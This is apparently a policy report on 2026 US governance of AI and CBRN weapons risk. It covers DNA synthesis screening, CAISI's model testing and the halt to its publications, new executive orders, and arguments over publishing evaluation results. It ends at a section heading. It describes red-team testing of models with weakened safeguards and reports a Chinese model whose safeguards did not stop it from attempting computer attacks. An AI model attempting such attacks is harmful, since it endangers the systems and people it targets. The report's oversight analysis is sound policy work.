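The main change is in who checks the suppliers, which largely vouched for themselves under the 2024 framework. According to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, NIST will now write standards for the screening systems and verify that the systems work, while the health and agriculture departments keep a public list of approved suppliers. Suppliers must also verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

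The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy is much tougher than the voluntary approach Callahan's office had preferred for AI developers.

The policy still has a large gap because it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that also serve federal grantees may decide to screen everyone, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that those with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost. CSET made a similar complaint about Biden's version in 2023. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy as a start but also regretted that it covers only federally funded researchers, according to 王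 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of coverage in *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried that the rules for tabletop machines apply only to new ones, when laboratories already have many older ones.

Funding could be another problem, since NIST has a lot to do in a short time and its duties depend on the money available. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure the money would come.

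Only Congress can extend the requirement to everyone and prevent the next president from withdrawing it. Two bipartisan bills that would do so, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, were pending in November 2026. Unless enacted, both would expire when a new Congress convened in January 2027, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative was already aiming for a combined bill early in that Congress.

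### Testing standards for developers

The Homeland Security report had called for government standards for evaluating language models, with thresholds for unacceptably dangerous answers. The administration's AI Action Plan gave similar work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI Safety Institute. CAISI was to work with developers and other agencies to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks, including biological ones. It was also to help industry write voluntary standards and to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods.

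This only partly overlaps with the Homeland Security proposal. Callahan had expected developers to run the tests, but under the Plan a government center does some of the testing. This may work better, because a company that runs its own tests can interpret a borderline result in its own favor. But the testing relies on voluntary agreements with developers, and the provisions Hopkins describes set no threshold that a model must stay below.

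Hopkins thought CAISI should concentrate on dangers that could cause a pandemic, because dozens of costly tests for lesser harms would be hard to sustain. That focus would be narrower than the Homeland Security report's, which also covered chemical weapons and accidents. She also wanted CAISI to offer tests to the developers of a very few biological design tools. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also recommended testing the most advanced design tools, and warned that the administration's proposed budget cuts threatened both NIST and CAISI.

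Meanwhile, companies wrote their own rules. OpenAI published a framework in May 2026 that covers all four kinds of CBRN risk. In June, Anthropic proposed that governments require advanced developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the findings and answer to a government agency. Congress had not passed a broad AI law by mid-November, according to the Congressional Research Service, so federal law still did not generally require developers to run such tests.

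### Customer checks and the step into the laboratory

Callahan's office had proposed customer checks for scientific databases, biological design tools and remotely operated laboratories. The November 2026 policy requires such checks for buyers of synthetic DNA and synthesis machines, which screening rules had covered before that proposal. The Congressional Research Service notes that the policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of design tools or AI models. Someone could therefore use a design tool without an identity check and face one only when ordering the DNA.

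That may be the better place for a check if making the weapon is the hard part, as Callahan believed. It would do less against someone who already has the materials and needs only information.

Some companies restrict access without a federal rule. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in August 2026 that protein design and other biology research capabilities were not generally available in its most capable model. This resembles what Callahan's office wanted, but a company can change its policy at any time, and its competitors don't have to follow it.

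The report had also urged extra care at the "digital-to-physical frontier". In July 2026, the White House adopted a policy on high-risk life sciences research that makes a similar distinction. The policy covers plans to use the results of computer work to create or modify a dangerous biological agent, but it does not prohibit the computer work itself, including the development of design software, unless a "country of concern" or similar entity is involved.

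Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, said that researchers, institutions and funders would be accountable for evaluating and reporting on high-risk research, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The policy came from Trump's May 2025 order on biological research and mainly targets "gain-of-function" research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. Officials could have drawn the same line without reading the Homeland Security report, since work on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes the result.

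### Sensitive data and open models

The recommendation to keep the most dangerous biological data out of AI training has made little progress. In the AI Action Plan, the administration prioritized producing more and better data. It asked for minimum quality standards for biological data used in training, and suggested exploring a program to sequence the genomes of life on federal lands. In Congress, one bill (S. 4069) would have NIST help make biological datasets ready for AI.

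The Plan also called for secure computing facilities where approved users could work with restricted federal data. These would widen access to data that the government already restricts, whereas Callahan's office was worried about data that anyone can download. Hopkins, who saw the same gap, recommended that CAISI identify datasets that could contribute to a pandemic, and that the government make controlled access a condition of federal funding. She also questioned whether the results of an expensive American sequencing program should be open to adversaries.

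In August 2026, researchers at RAND were still calling for special access rules for the riskiest data. Their lead author, Steph Guerra, told Owens that biological data was "freely out there and open". She also supported large new data projects, so the two aims are compatible in principle. But as the National Academies noted, nobody can say reliably which data are dangerous. The administration's choice to expand the data first is therefore understandable, but it will be hard to reverse because people keep copies of what they download.

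The office's proposal for graded release of code and model weights also fits poorly with the Plan, which has a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. Developers may still withhold risky models, but federal policy now leans toward release.

### Safe harbor and classification

It is not known whether any agency took up the office's proposal for a safe harbor to protect people who report problems. The newer policies rely more on penalties. Researchers can lose their funding for breaking the rules, and DNA suppliers must report suspicious orders. Penalties may discourage carelessness, but they could also discourage the admissions that the safe harbor was meant to encourage.

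It is also unknown whether agencies adopted the proposed common guidance on classification. They could have done so privately, since guidance on what to keep secret may itself be sensitive. The need for it has probably grown. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations but works with national security agencies that handle secrets, so officials must regularly decide which results a company may see.

### The board and the office

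The Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board was the first of the two bodies to go. On January 20, 2025, the acting Homeland Security secretary ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees, according to a letter of protest from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025). That left the board without members, and the department abolished it on March 7, along with seven other advisory bodies. The department's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) cites a February order on shrinking the bureaucracy, not the revocation of Biden's AI order.

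The CWMD office lasted longer, though it was in trouble well before Trump returned. Congress let its authorization expire in December 2023, Federal News Network reported. Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS* reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting group, was close to shutting the office, which then had just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors. Callahan, who had left in 2025, defended her old staff in The Hill. Her article, *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, opens with an imagined chemical attack by drones on a packed stadium.

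In February 2026, a House Republican introduced a bill to extend the office's authorization, and the bill went to committee (PolicySoup's *H.R. 7512* (2026)). Legis1 reported that Congress instead used the Homeland Security spending law to accept the administration's plan to break up the office. The House passed that law on April 30, 2026, ending a shutdown of the department, according to fedbudgetguy's *Homeland Security Appropriations*.

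*DHS CWMD Office to Close* (Coyle, 2026), a post by a specialist blogger on chemical security, reported that the office's functions, money and staff had moved to other parts of the department. A training group went to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and radiation detection went to Customs and Border Protection. A summary of the bill by House Appropriations Committee Democrats listed $38 million for buying radiation detection equipment. Coyle thought both moves made sense but expected the subject to lose influence, because a civil service coordinator was replacing an assistant secretary. The law that established the office still describes one led by an assistant secretary, and Coyle urged Congress to rewrite it.

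None of these accounts identifies who took over the office's work on AI. Radiation detectors and training courses are easy to reassign because other agencies already do similar work. An unfinished list of recommendations to other departments is more likely to go unassigned. The AI report did not save the office, although Callahan had once said it showed the office's value.

### Did the report influence later policy?

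The best evidence of influence would be a citation, or an official who said that the report had shaped a decision. If a later policy used an unusual phrase such as "digital-to-physical frontier" or "tactical exclusion", that would also suggest that somebody had read the report. General ideas such as testing models or checking customers are weak evidence, because many people were proposing them before the report came out.

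The AI Action Plan's biosecurity provisions have other documented or likely origins. Hopkins connects the screening provision to Trump's May 2025 order and, through it, to Biden's. She compares the proposed testbeds to a provision of Biden's order, and CAISI's testing to the October 2024 national security memorandum. Her center had also recommended several of the measures. CSIS points to an older precedent, Trump's 2018 biodefense strategy, which included a promise to prevent the misuse of biotechnology. Because the provisions have so many possible sources, the Plan's resemblance to the Homeland Security report is poor evidence that the Plan drew on it.

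In Congress, supporters of DNA screening have cited the two presidents' orders. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in a January 2026 summary of one bill that the bill built on both orders, and also mentioned an earlier bill and a letter signed by five Republicans and five Democrats. Senator Ossoff's letter covers the same history and cites scientific papers on AI and toxic molecules, but not the Homeland Security report. He sent copies to the commerce and health secretaries, the head of NIST and the national security adviser, but not to the Homeland Security secretary, so he apparently did not see that department as central to the problem.

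*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, an August 2026 policy brief (Hopkins, 2026), attributes the momentum behind screening to bipartisan concern about national security, support from industry and a series of biosecurity incidents. These seem more plausible causes than a report that dealt mainly with other measures.

Two other bills are closer to the subject of the Homeland Security report. The Engineering Biology Readiness Act (S. 4363) would add the risks of engineered biology to the government's next biodefense threat assessment, much as Callahan's office had wanted to add AI to biodefense planning. According to Legis1, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act (S. 3952) would require a study of safeguards against using AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. Neither bill is known to be based on the report.

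The Congressional Research Service does not mention the report in its November 2026 brief on AI and biosecurity, although the brief covers cloud laboratories, design tools and both of the year's new White House policies. A member of Congress who relied on the brief would not learn that the report existed. But the brief is short, so the omission doesn't prove that the Service thought the report unimportant.

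An August 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center may have a more personal connection to the Homeland Security report. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, who led the study, was Biden's homeland security adviser when the report reached the White House. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) has chapters or sections on general-purpose AI models, biological data, design tools and DNA screening. The first three were also major subjects of the Homeland Security report. It is unconfirmed whether the study cites that report, and anyone writing about AI and biosecurity in 2026 would probably have covered the same subjects.

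The report could also have had an influence that isn't publicly documented. Callahan had expected the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, to turn her experts' knowledge into guidance for developers. Staff there may have used the report, or what they learned while Homeland Security was preparing it, when they designed their own tests.

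## How has the government tested AI for weapons risk since, and who sees the results?

Since October 2024, the government has moved from writing single reports on AI and weapons to testing new models as companies develop them. Most results go to officials and the companies concerned. In June 2026, the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI, the government's main AI testing center, to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. That month Trump also ordered a second testing process, led by other agencies. The public terms of that process cover hacking but not CBRN weapons.

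| Arrangement | CBRN risks covered | Who receives the results | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security memorandum of October 2024 (rescinded June 2026) | All four kinds | The president, agencies and developers | The memorandum, but not its classified annex |
| TRAINS taskforce, November 2024 | All four kinds | Presumably its member agencies | Its membership and purpose |
| CAISI's agreements with five developers, 2024 to 2026 | National security risks, including biological ones | CAISI and the developers | Some evaluations until June 2026, and one on hacking that July |
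| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | None named | Agencies, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" | The order, but not the testing framework |
| NSPM-11, the memorandum of June 2026 | None named | Agencies and the White House | The memorandum, but not its classified annex |

### The October 2024 memorandum

Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* on October 24, 2024. Much of it concerns how military and intelligence agencies should buy and use AI, but section 3.3 also gave agencies lasting duties to test commercial models.

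He divided the work by subject. The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, would lead unclassified testing for biological, chemical and hacking risks, and for harm a model might cause when acting on its own. NNSA would lead on nuclear and radiological risks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government communications, would run classified tests on hacking. Companies could decline to take part.

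The institute had until April 22, 2025, to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". It also had to write guidance for developers on measuring whether a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

NNSA's instructions were more detailed. It had to build facilities that could test models using Restricted Data, write automated tests and keep them up to date, and find secure ways to bring companies' models into the facilities. It then had to finish its first evaluations of a model within 30 days of receiving it. This was demanding, since NNSA's pilot tests of Claude had lasted many months. But the 30 days didn't include the time needed to move the model into a secure system, because they began only when the model reached NNSA at the right classification level.

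NNSA also had to test models as the developer supplied them and, where appropriate, after modifications that might improve their performance. Tests of modified models are a better guide to what could happen if someone stole a model and trained it further.

Classified testing for chemical and biological risks was at an earlier stage. The Biden administration gave the Energy Department, Homeland Security and the institute 210 days to write a plan for it. One question for the plan was how to keep such tests from being "misconstrued as offensive capability development". This matters because treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, and another country might mistake secret research on how AI could help make them for a weapons program.

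Homeland Security was responsible for continually supplying information on threats and helping to interpret the results. The CWMD office was the obvious part of the department to do this work, though Biden's instructions did not name it. That office was broken up in 2026, and it is unclear who would do the work now.

Some other duties in the memorandum resemble the office's recommendations, published four months earlier. Agencies had to support tools for screening orders sent to cloud labs. The National Science Foundation had to try to convene universities and journals to write voluntary standards for publishing biological and chemical models and data. These duties are closer to what Callahan's office wanted than most of what Trump later adopted. Biden linked the publishing standards to sections 4.4 and 4.7 of his 2023 order, so the Homeland Security report was at most one influence on them.

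The memorandum also replaced the single report to the president with annual ones. The AI Safety Institute had to report its safety findings, whether developers needed to fix anything, and how good the testing methods were. The Energy Department had to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks, and to recommend any steps needed to stop models from disclosing Restricted Data. Both reports were first due by July 21, 2025. Agencies that tested models also had to share their results with the institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules, and the institute would pass serious concerns to the developer.

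Neither annual report had to be public, and no official is known to have released one. The first pair was due six months into Trump's term, while the memorandum was still in force. Trump rescinded the memorandum on June 5, 2026, about six weeks before the second pair was due.

### The TRAINS taskforce

On November 20, 2024, the AI Safety Institute set up a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) to coordinate this testing. The institute chaired the group, and the first members were the departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024). The Energy Department brought ten of its national laboratories, including the weapons laboratories Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore.

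The members were to develop new tests and assess risks together, and to red-team models. Their subjects included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses. Pooling staff made sense because a small office in the Commerce Department could not employ its own weapons designers and virologists.

The Department of Energy described the taskforce as a way to carry out the October memorandum, but the department did not promise to publish any findings when it announced the taskforce. The taskforce has had no presidential instruction supporting it since Trump rescinded that memorandum. It is not publicly known whether the taskforce still meets.

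### CAISI's agreements with developers

The institute already had access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through agreements it announced in August 2024 and later renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026, and brought the number of companies to five.

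Under the new agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release. Developers may also supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, as Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) explains. These versions matter for weapons testing because when a model refuses a question, testers can't see what it could tell someone who got around its safeguards. To learn how hard the safeguards are to get around, CAISI would also have to test the version that customers use.

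The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Publishing any reports was therefore CAISI's choice, which officials could reverse without breaking a promise. In an August letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited news reports that CAISI had also removed documentation about its testing agreements.

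CAISI does not need an agreement to test a model that anyone can download. For instance, it has published research on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It put the Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA in charge of a new system for examining models before release. They had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, CAISI's parent body, but the order did not mention CAISI itself.

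The system begins with classified tests of how well AI models can attack or defend computer systems. The agencies had 60 days, until August 1, to develop the tests and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting other officials.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company could ask the government whether a model still under development was covered. If it was, the company could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The company and the government could choose those partners together. This early access was meant to give defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before a wider release.

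An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The 30-day limit matches the one Biden set for NNSA's evaluations, but NNSA could finish after a model was on sale. Here the government has to learn what it needs before the developer releases the model.

Trump also stated that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory license or approval for releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service warned that the system could miss risks if major developers stayed out, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow or if the review was too short. It added that the order came with no new money and left unclear who should do some of the technical work. It also reported that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.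 That action might make companies more reluctant to refuse a voluntary request.

### Does the new system cover CBRN weapons?

Trump's order does not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which Biden's 2023 order put first among its examples of serious risks. Only a model's skill at hacking or cyber defense can bring it into the system. The order's other provisions concern protecting government networks, fixing software flaws, hiring cybersecurity staff and prosecuting hackers.

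The gap is clearest for biological design tools. A model trained on protein sequences probably can't hack into a computer, so the system wouldn't cover it, no matter how dangerous its designs were. The gap is smaller for general-purpose models, because those good enough at hacking to be covered are probably also among the best at biology. Once officials have such a model, the order doesn't prevent them from testing it for weapons risks too, if the developer agrees.

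Whether they do may depend on the framework, which the public cannot read. The White House finished it in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the administration that month. But in early November, the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Trump's order describes the benchmarking process as classified, but not the framework for developers.

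On June 5, Trump issued a second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded and replaced Biden's October 2024 memorandum. Its public text doesn't mention CBRN weapons either. It is mainly about getting advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly.

NSPM-11 does require testing, but for a different purpose. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until October 3, to propose standard methods for checking whether AI systems used in national security work, resist attack and stay under control. These checks don't obviously cover whether an outsider could use a commercial model to make a weapon. Agencies must also work with willing companies to protect advanced AI from theft, including through joint red-teaming.

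A classified annex "to address sensitive national security issues" was due within 90 days, by September 3. It could contain instructions on CBRN testing, since Biden had also put sensitive matters in an annex. But Biden set out the CBRN testing duties in his public text, so outsiders knew which agency was responsible and when it had to report.

Based on the public evidence, neither of Trump's June documents covers CBRN risks. CAISI still has its broader task under the AI Action Plan, including on biology, but the plan is a statement of policy, which is easier to neglect than an order with deadlines.

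NNSA can presumably continue its nuclear tests under its existing powers, but the October memorandum no longer requires it to test new models or report on them each year. NSPM-11 may also affect NNSA's work with Anthropic. The White House told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against NSPM-11's policies, but allowed exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements".

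### The halt to CAISI's publications

On June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources in reporting that administration officials had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on its reviews of AI models. Gizmodo described the instruction as a pause while officials put the order into effect, but Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, described it as a direction to stop. Both accounts rely on the Journal's story, so they do not independently confirm it.

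The reported reason was growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Yet Trump had left biology out of the order he had just signed. If the report is right, officials considered biological risk serious enough to justify secrecy but did not make it part of the new testing system.

Officials may also have fought over who should do the testing. The Journal's sources named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The newspaper described the order as a win for him and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. They expected CAISI to keep testing models and sharing its findings inside the government.

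The White House did not confirm or deny the instruction. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contributed. Neither the White House nor CAISI immediately responded to Gizmodo.

Members of both parties objected. On June 30, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the head of OSTP, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research*, 2026). He wanted CAISI and the NSA to work together, and did not object to the NSA's role. In August, Khanna asked the Commerce Secretary to explain by September 1 why officials had blocked CAISI's reports.

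The halt was not complete at first. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart published a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to attack computer systems. But Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, even though it was supposed to publish such evaluations "as appropriate" under the AI Action Plan. Because the July assessment covered a foreign model's hacking abilities, it gave the public no information about whether American models could help someone make a weapon.

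The Associated Press reported on November 8 that the center had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026), so the halt looked more general by then. If the June instruction was only a pause while agencies set up the new system, it had lasted well beyond August, when the White House finished the testing framework.

### Who CAISI answers to

CAISI also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, lost the job in April 2026 after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, then took over as acting director and still had both jobs in November. The center's budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

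CAISI also changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), presumably to match Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which Trump signed on September 29. NASA is changing its communications to match the order, according to *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page updated in November 2026.

In October, the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarized a story in The Information. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had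 himself invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier to help manage the center.

If that is right, Cairncross was already helping to run CAISI when he reportedly told it to stop publishing. His office also controls the framework documents that the administration declined to release, so much of what the public can learn about either testing system depends on him.

The Associated Press gave a slightly different account in November. Two former government officials said the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An informal arrangement may be harder for Congress to oversee than a transfer, because it can leave the Commerce Department formally responsible for decisions made elsewhere.

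Critics told the Associated Press they feared political officials could change or mute findings on subjects such as bioweapons to please the technology industry. Others thought the center could gain more influence and money by being closer to the president. Both could happen, but more influence and money would do little for the public if the center still could not publish.

The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the center. It said in its statement that Trump had asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on the risks of AI. In the version of the statement ABC News published, the White House does not say whether the report will cover CBRN weapons or be made public.

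## Should such assessments be made public?

Most people who write about AI and weapons want some test results published, but not all. They mostly disagree about how much detail to publish, from a one-line conclusion to a full record of questions and answers. For chemistry and biology, publishing conclusions, effect sizes and outlines of methods seems right, because readers need little else to judge a claim and attackers gain little from it. Nuclear assessments are harder because the law lets officials publish much less.

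### The case for secrecy

A detailed test report could help someone who wants a weapon choose more quickly among the many AI models and possible approaches. It might reveal that one model answers questions other models refuse, or that beginners with a chatbot complete most of a task but fail at one particular point. The attacker would then know which model to use and what kind of help to look for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises testers in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* not to draw undue attention to especially vulnerable models.

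The problem is worse in biology, because a lack of know-how is such a large part of what stops people from making biological weapons. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argued that biological information, rather than materials, was increasingly the main security concern. Secrecy is also easier to reverse than publication, because officials can't take back a result once they have published it.

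Publishing government testers' detailed scores would give attackers information that is hard to get alone. Attackers can try the models themselves, but this takes time and the company may notice. A beginner also can't reliably tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. Government testers can, and they may have versions of a model without safeguards. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold scores on particular tasks, but a much weaker reason to withhold an average across many.

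For nuclear weapons, the law on Restricted Data largely determines what can be published. But that law protects information about weapons, and it's hard to see how a report's completion date would qualify. Anthropic published error rates for the nuclear classifier it built with NNSA, so at least some aggregate figures from work that involves secrets can be made public.

Companies may also be more candid in private. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or giving competitors an advantage. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities, including CBRN ones. Recipients may use what they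 learn only for safety and security. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, a 2025 comparison of three companies' reports, notes that several developers also share many details of their tests with bodies such as national AI safety institutes.

This argument is stronger for the US government than for most regulators, because its testing is voluntary. A company that expects embarrassing publicity can decline to hand over its next model. But Google, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026, when CAISI was still publishing some evaluations, so the prospect of publicity evidently didn't deter them. They may have expected the publicity to fall mainly on other companies. The evidence that private sharing helps is also hard to check. The Frontier Model Forum says its agreement led to "concrete safety and security improvements" in its first year but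 doesn't describe any.

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) makes a better case for confidential channels. She describes how the government forced Anthropic to take down two models on June 12, 2026, over a weakness in their safeguards that the company called narrow. Anthropic restored access on June 30. Hersman thinks the two sides improvised because they had no shared facts and no routine way to exchange sensitive information. She expects knowledge of how hostile groups seek dangerous AI capabilities to stay highly classified, so she wants officials and companies to build trusted channels before a similar crisis over biology. Such channels would help officials and companies, but outsiders would still have no way to judge which side had been right in June.

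### The case for publication

A test result means little to readers who don't know how the testers got it. If a model scores badly on dangerous biology, it may lack the knowledge, or the testers may have asked poor questions, or safeguards may have blocked the answers. Only the first explanation suggests that the model would be safe if somebody removed the safeguards.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose 28 items for AI companies to report about chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. The items include the exact version of the model, the safeguards in place, how well people do on the same test, and what result would have changed the company's conclusion. The researchers consulted 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and other organizations. They write that companies often leave out basic details, or alter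 a published benchmark without clearly explaining how. Their checklist measures only how well a company reports its tests, so a company could score highly while describing a bad test of a dangerous model.

They also point to companies that misled the public about safety. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars, and Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. These companies had products to sell, and government offices have interests too. For example, the CWMD office was at risk of closure while it was writing about the danger of AI. Publication would help readers catch both exaggeration and false reassurance, and McCaslin and colleagues want to prevent both too much caution and too little.

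Publication also helps Congress supervise agencies. Lawmakers can read classified assessments, but they can't show them to an independent statistician or quote them in a public debate, and voters can't see them at all. Members of both parties objected when officials reportedly halted CAISI's public reports. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* (Rosen and O'Brien), Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, says the government should balance transparency, congressional oversight and national security when it decides which models count as "covered" under Executive Order 14409. Her proposal is sensible but doesn't specify how much the government should disclose.

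Some developers, such as a university group that releases a biology model for anyone to download, have no security clearances and are outside the big companies' sharing agreement. They also can't recall the model if someone later finds a problem. Anything published for these developers is available to attackers too. But the developers only need to know that a certain kind of model has reached a worrying level and how to test for it, while attackers need the answers to the test questions. General guidance of the kind Callahan wanted is therefore safer to publish than the questions.

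### Graded release

McCaslin and colleagues don't want everything published either. Under their standard, a company can leave sensitive details out of its public report if it gives them to an independent party, such as an AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that party in the report. Their sample test question has the pathogen and the procedure blacked out, with a note that the question is about average in difficulty for the test, so readers can judge how demanding the test is without seeing the sensitive details.

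The Frontier Model Forum offers the most detailed scheme, with three levels of access:

- **The public** would see the research question, an outline of the methods, the participants' background, the main findings and the study's limitations. Usually it would also learn which models were involved.
- **Trusted networks** of agencies, researchers and other developers would see detailed methods and complete descriptions of the threats that worry the testers.
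- **Those directly responsible for safety**, such as the model's developer and sometimes the government, would see specific vulnerabilities and training data.

A vulnerability could be disclosed more widely once the developer had fixed it or after a set period, such as 12 months.

Lewis and colleagues suggest the simpler principle of releasing information in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors compared with good ones. Almost any fact about biology could help somebody do harm, so asking who gains more from a fact is better than asking whether it is dangerous. But anyone applying the principle has to guess who will read the information and what those readers already know.

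More seriously, the Forum lets the amount of disclosure depend on the result. Some experts want extra openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can check the claim. If tests show that a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum says researchers may choose to publish little more than the overall level of risk. Each approach is reasonable alone, but together they would give the public plenty of evidence about safe models and very little about dangerous ones.

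Attackers could also learn to read an unusually short report as a sign that testers had withheld something useful to them. Testers could reduce this problem by deciding what to publish before they know the results. They would still need an exception for unfixed vulnerabilities, but the length of an ordinary report would no longer reveal what they had found.

### Where the positions part

The case for publication depends largely on whether aggregate results help an attacker. A result such as "novices did 40 percent better with AI" contains no instructions, but it might encourage someone to try, which the Frontier Model Forum calls an attention hazard. Homeland Security and Amodei have already made the danger public, though, so publishing a figure adds little encouragement, and a low one might even discourage people. There seems to be little direct evidence either way, and the Forum says its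 guidelines may change with further research on such hazards.

People also disagree about whether closed review catches errors. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard for covered models and also decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. Liu proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't rely on money from the developers they would assess. These assessors would add expertise but only limited independence, because the centers are sponsored by the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

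Reviewers with and without security clearances are good at finding different mistakes. Only someone with a clearance can tell whether a chatbot's answer matches a real weapon design. Far more people can spot a tiny sample or a missing comparison group, which requires no secret information. For instance, readers could tell from Anthropic's published percentages that the mix of prompts in its nuclear test was lopsided. The need to check secret facts therefore justifies using cleared reviewers, but it doesn't justify withholding a study's design from the public.

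The hardest disagreement is over who decides what to withhold. The agency or company that ran the test usually decides now, and either may want to hide a bad result for reasons unrelated to weapons. An independent reviewer would help only if it could speak publicly. CAISI is the obvious American candidate, but it could hardly vouch publicly for companies' reports while officials were stopping it from publishing its own.

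### Testing the claim that AI lowers barriers

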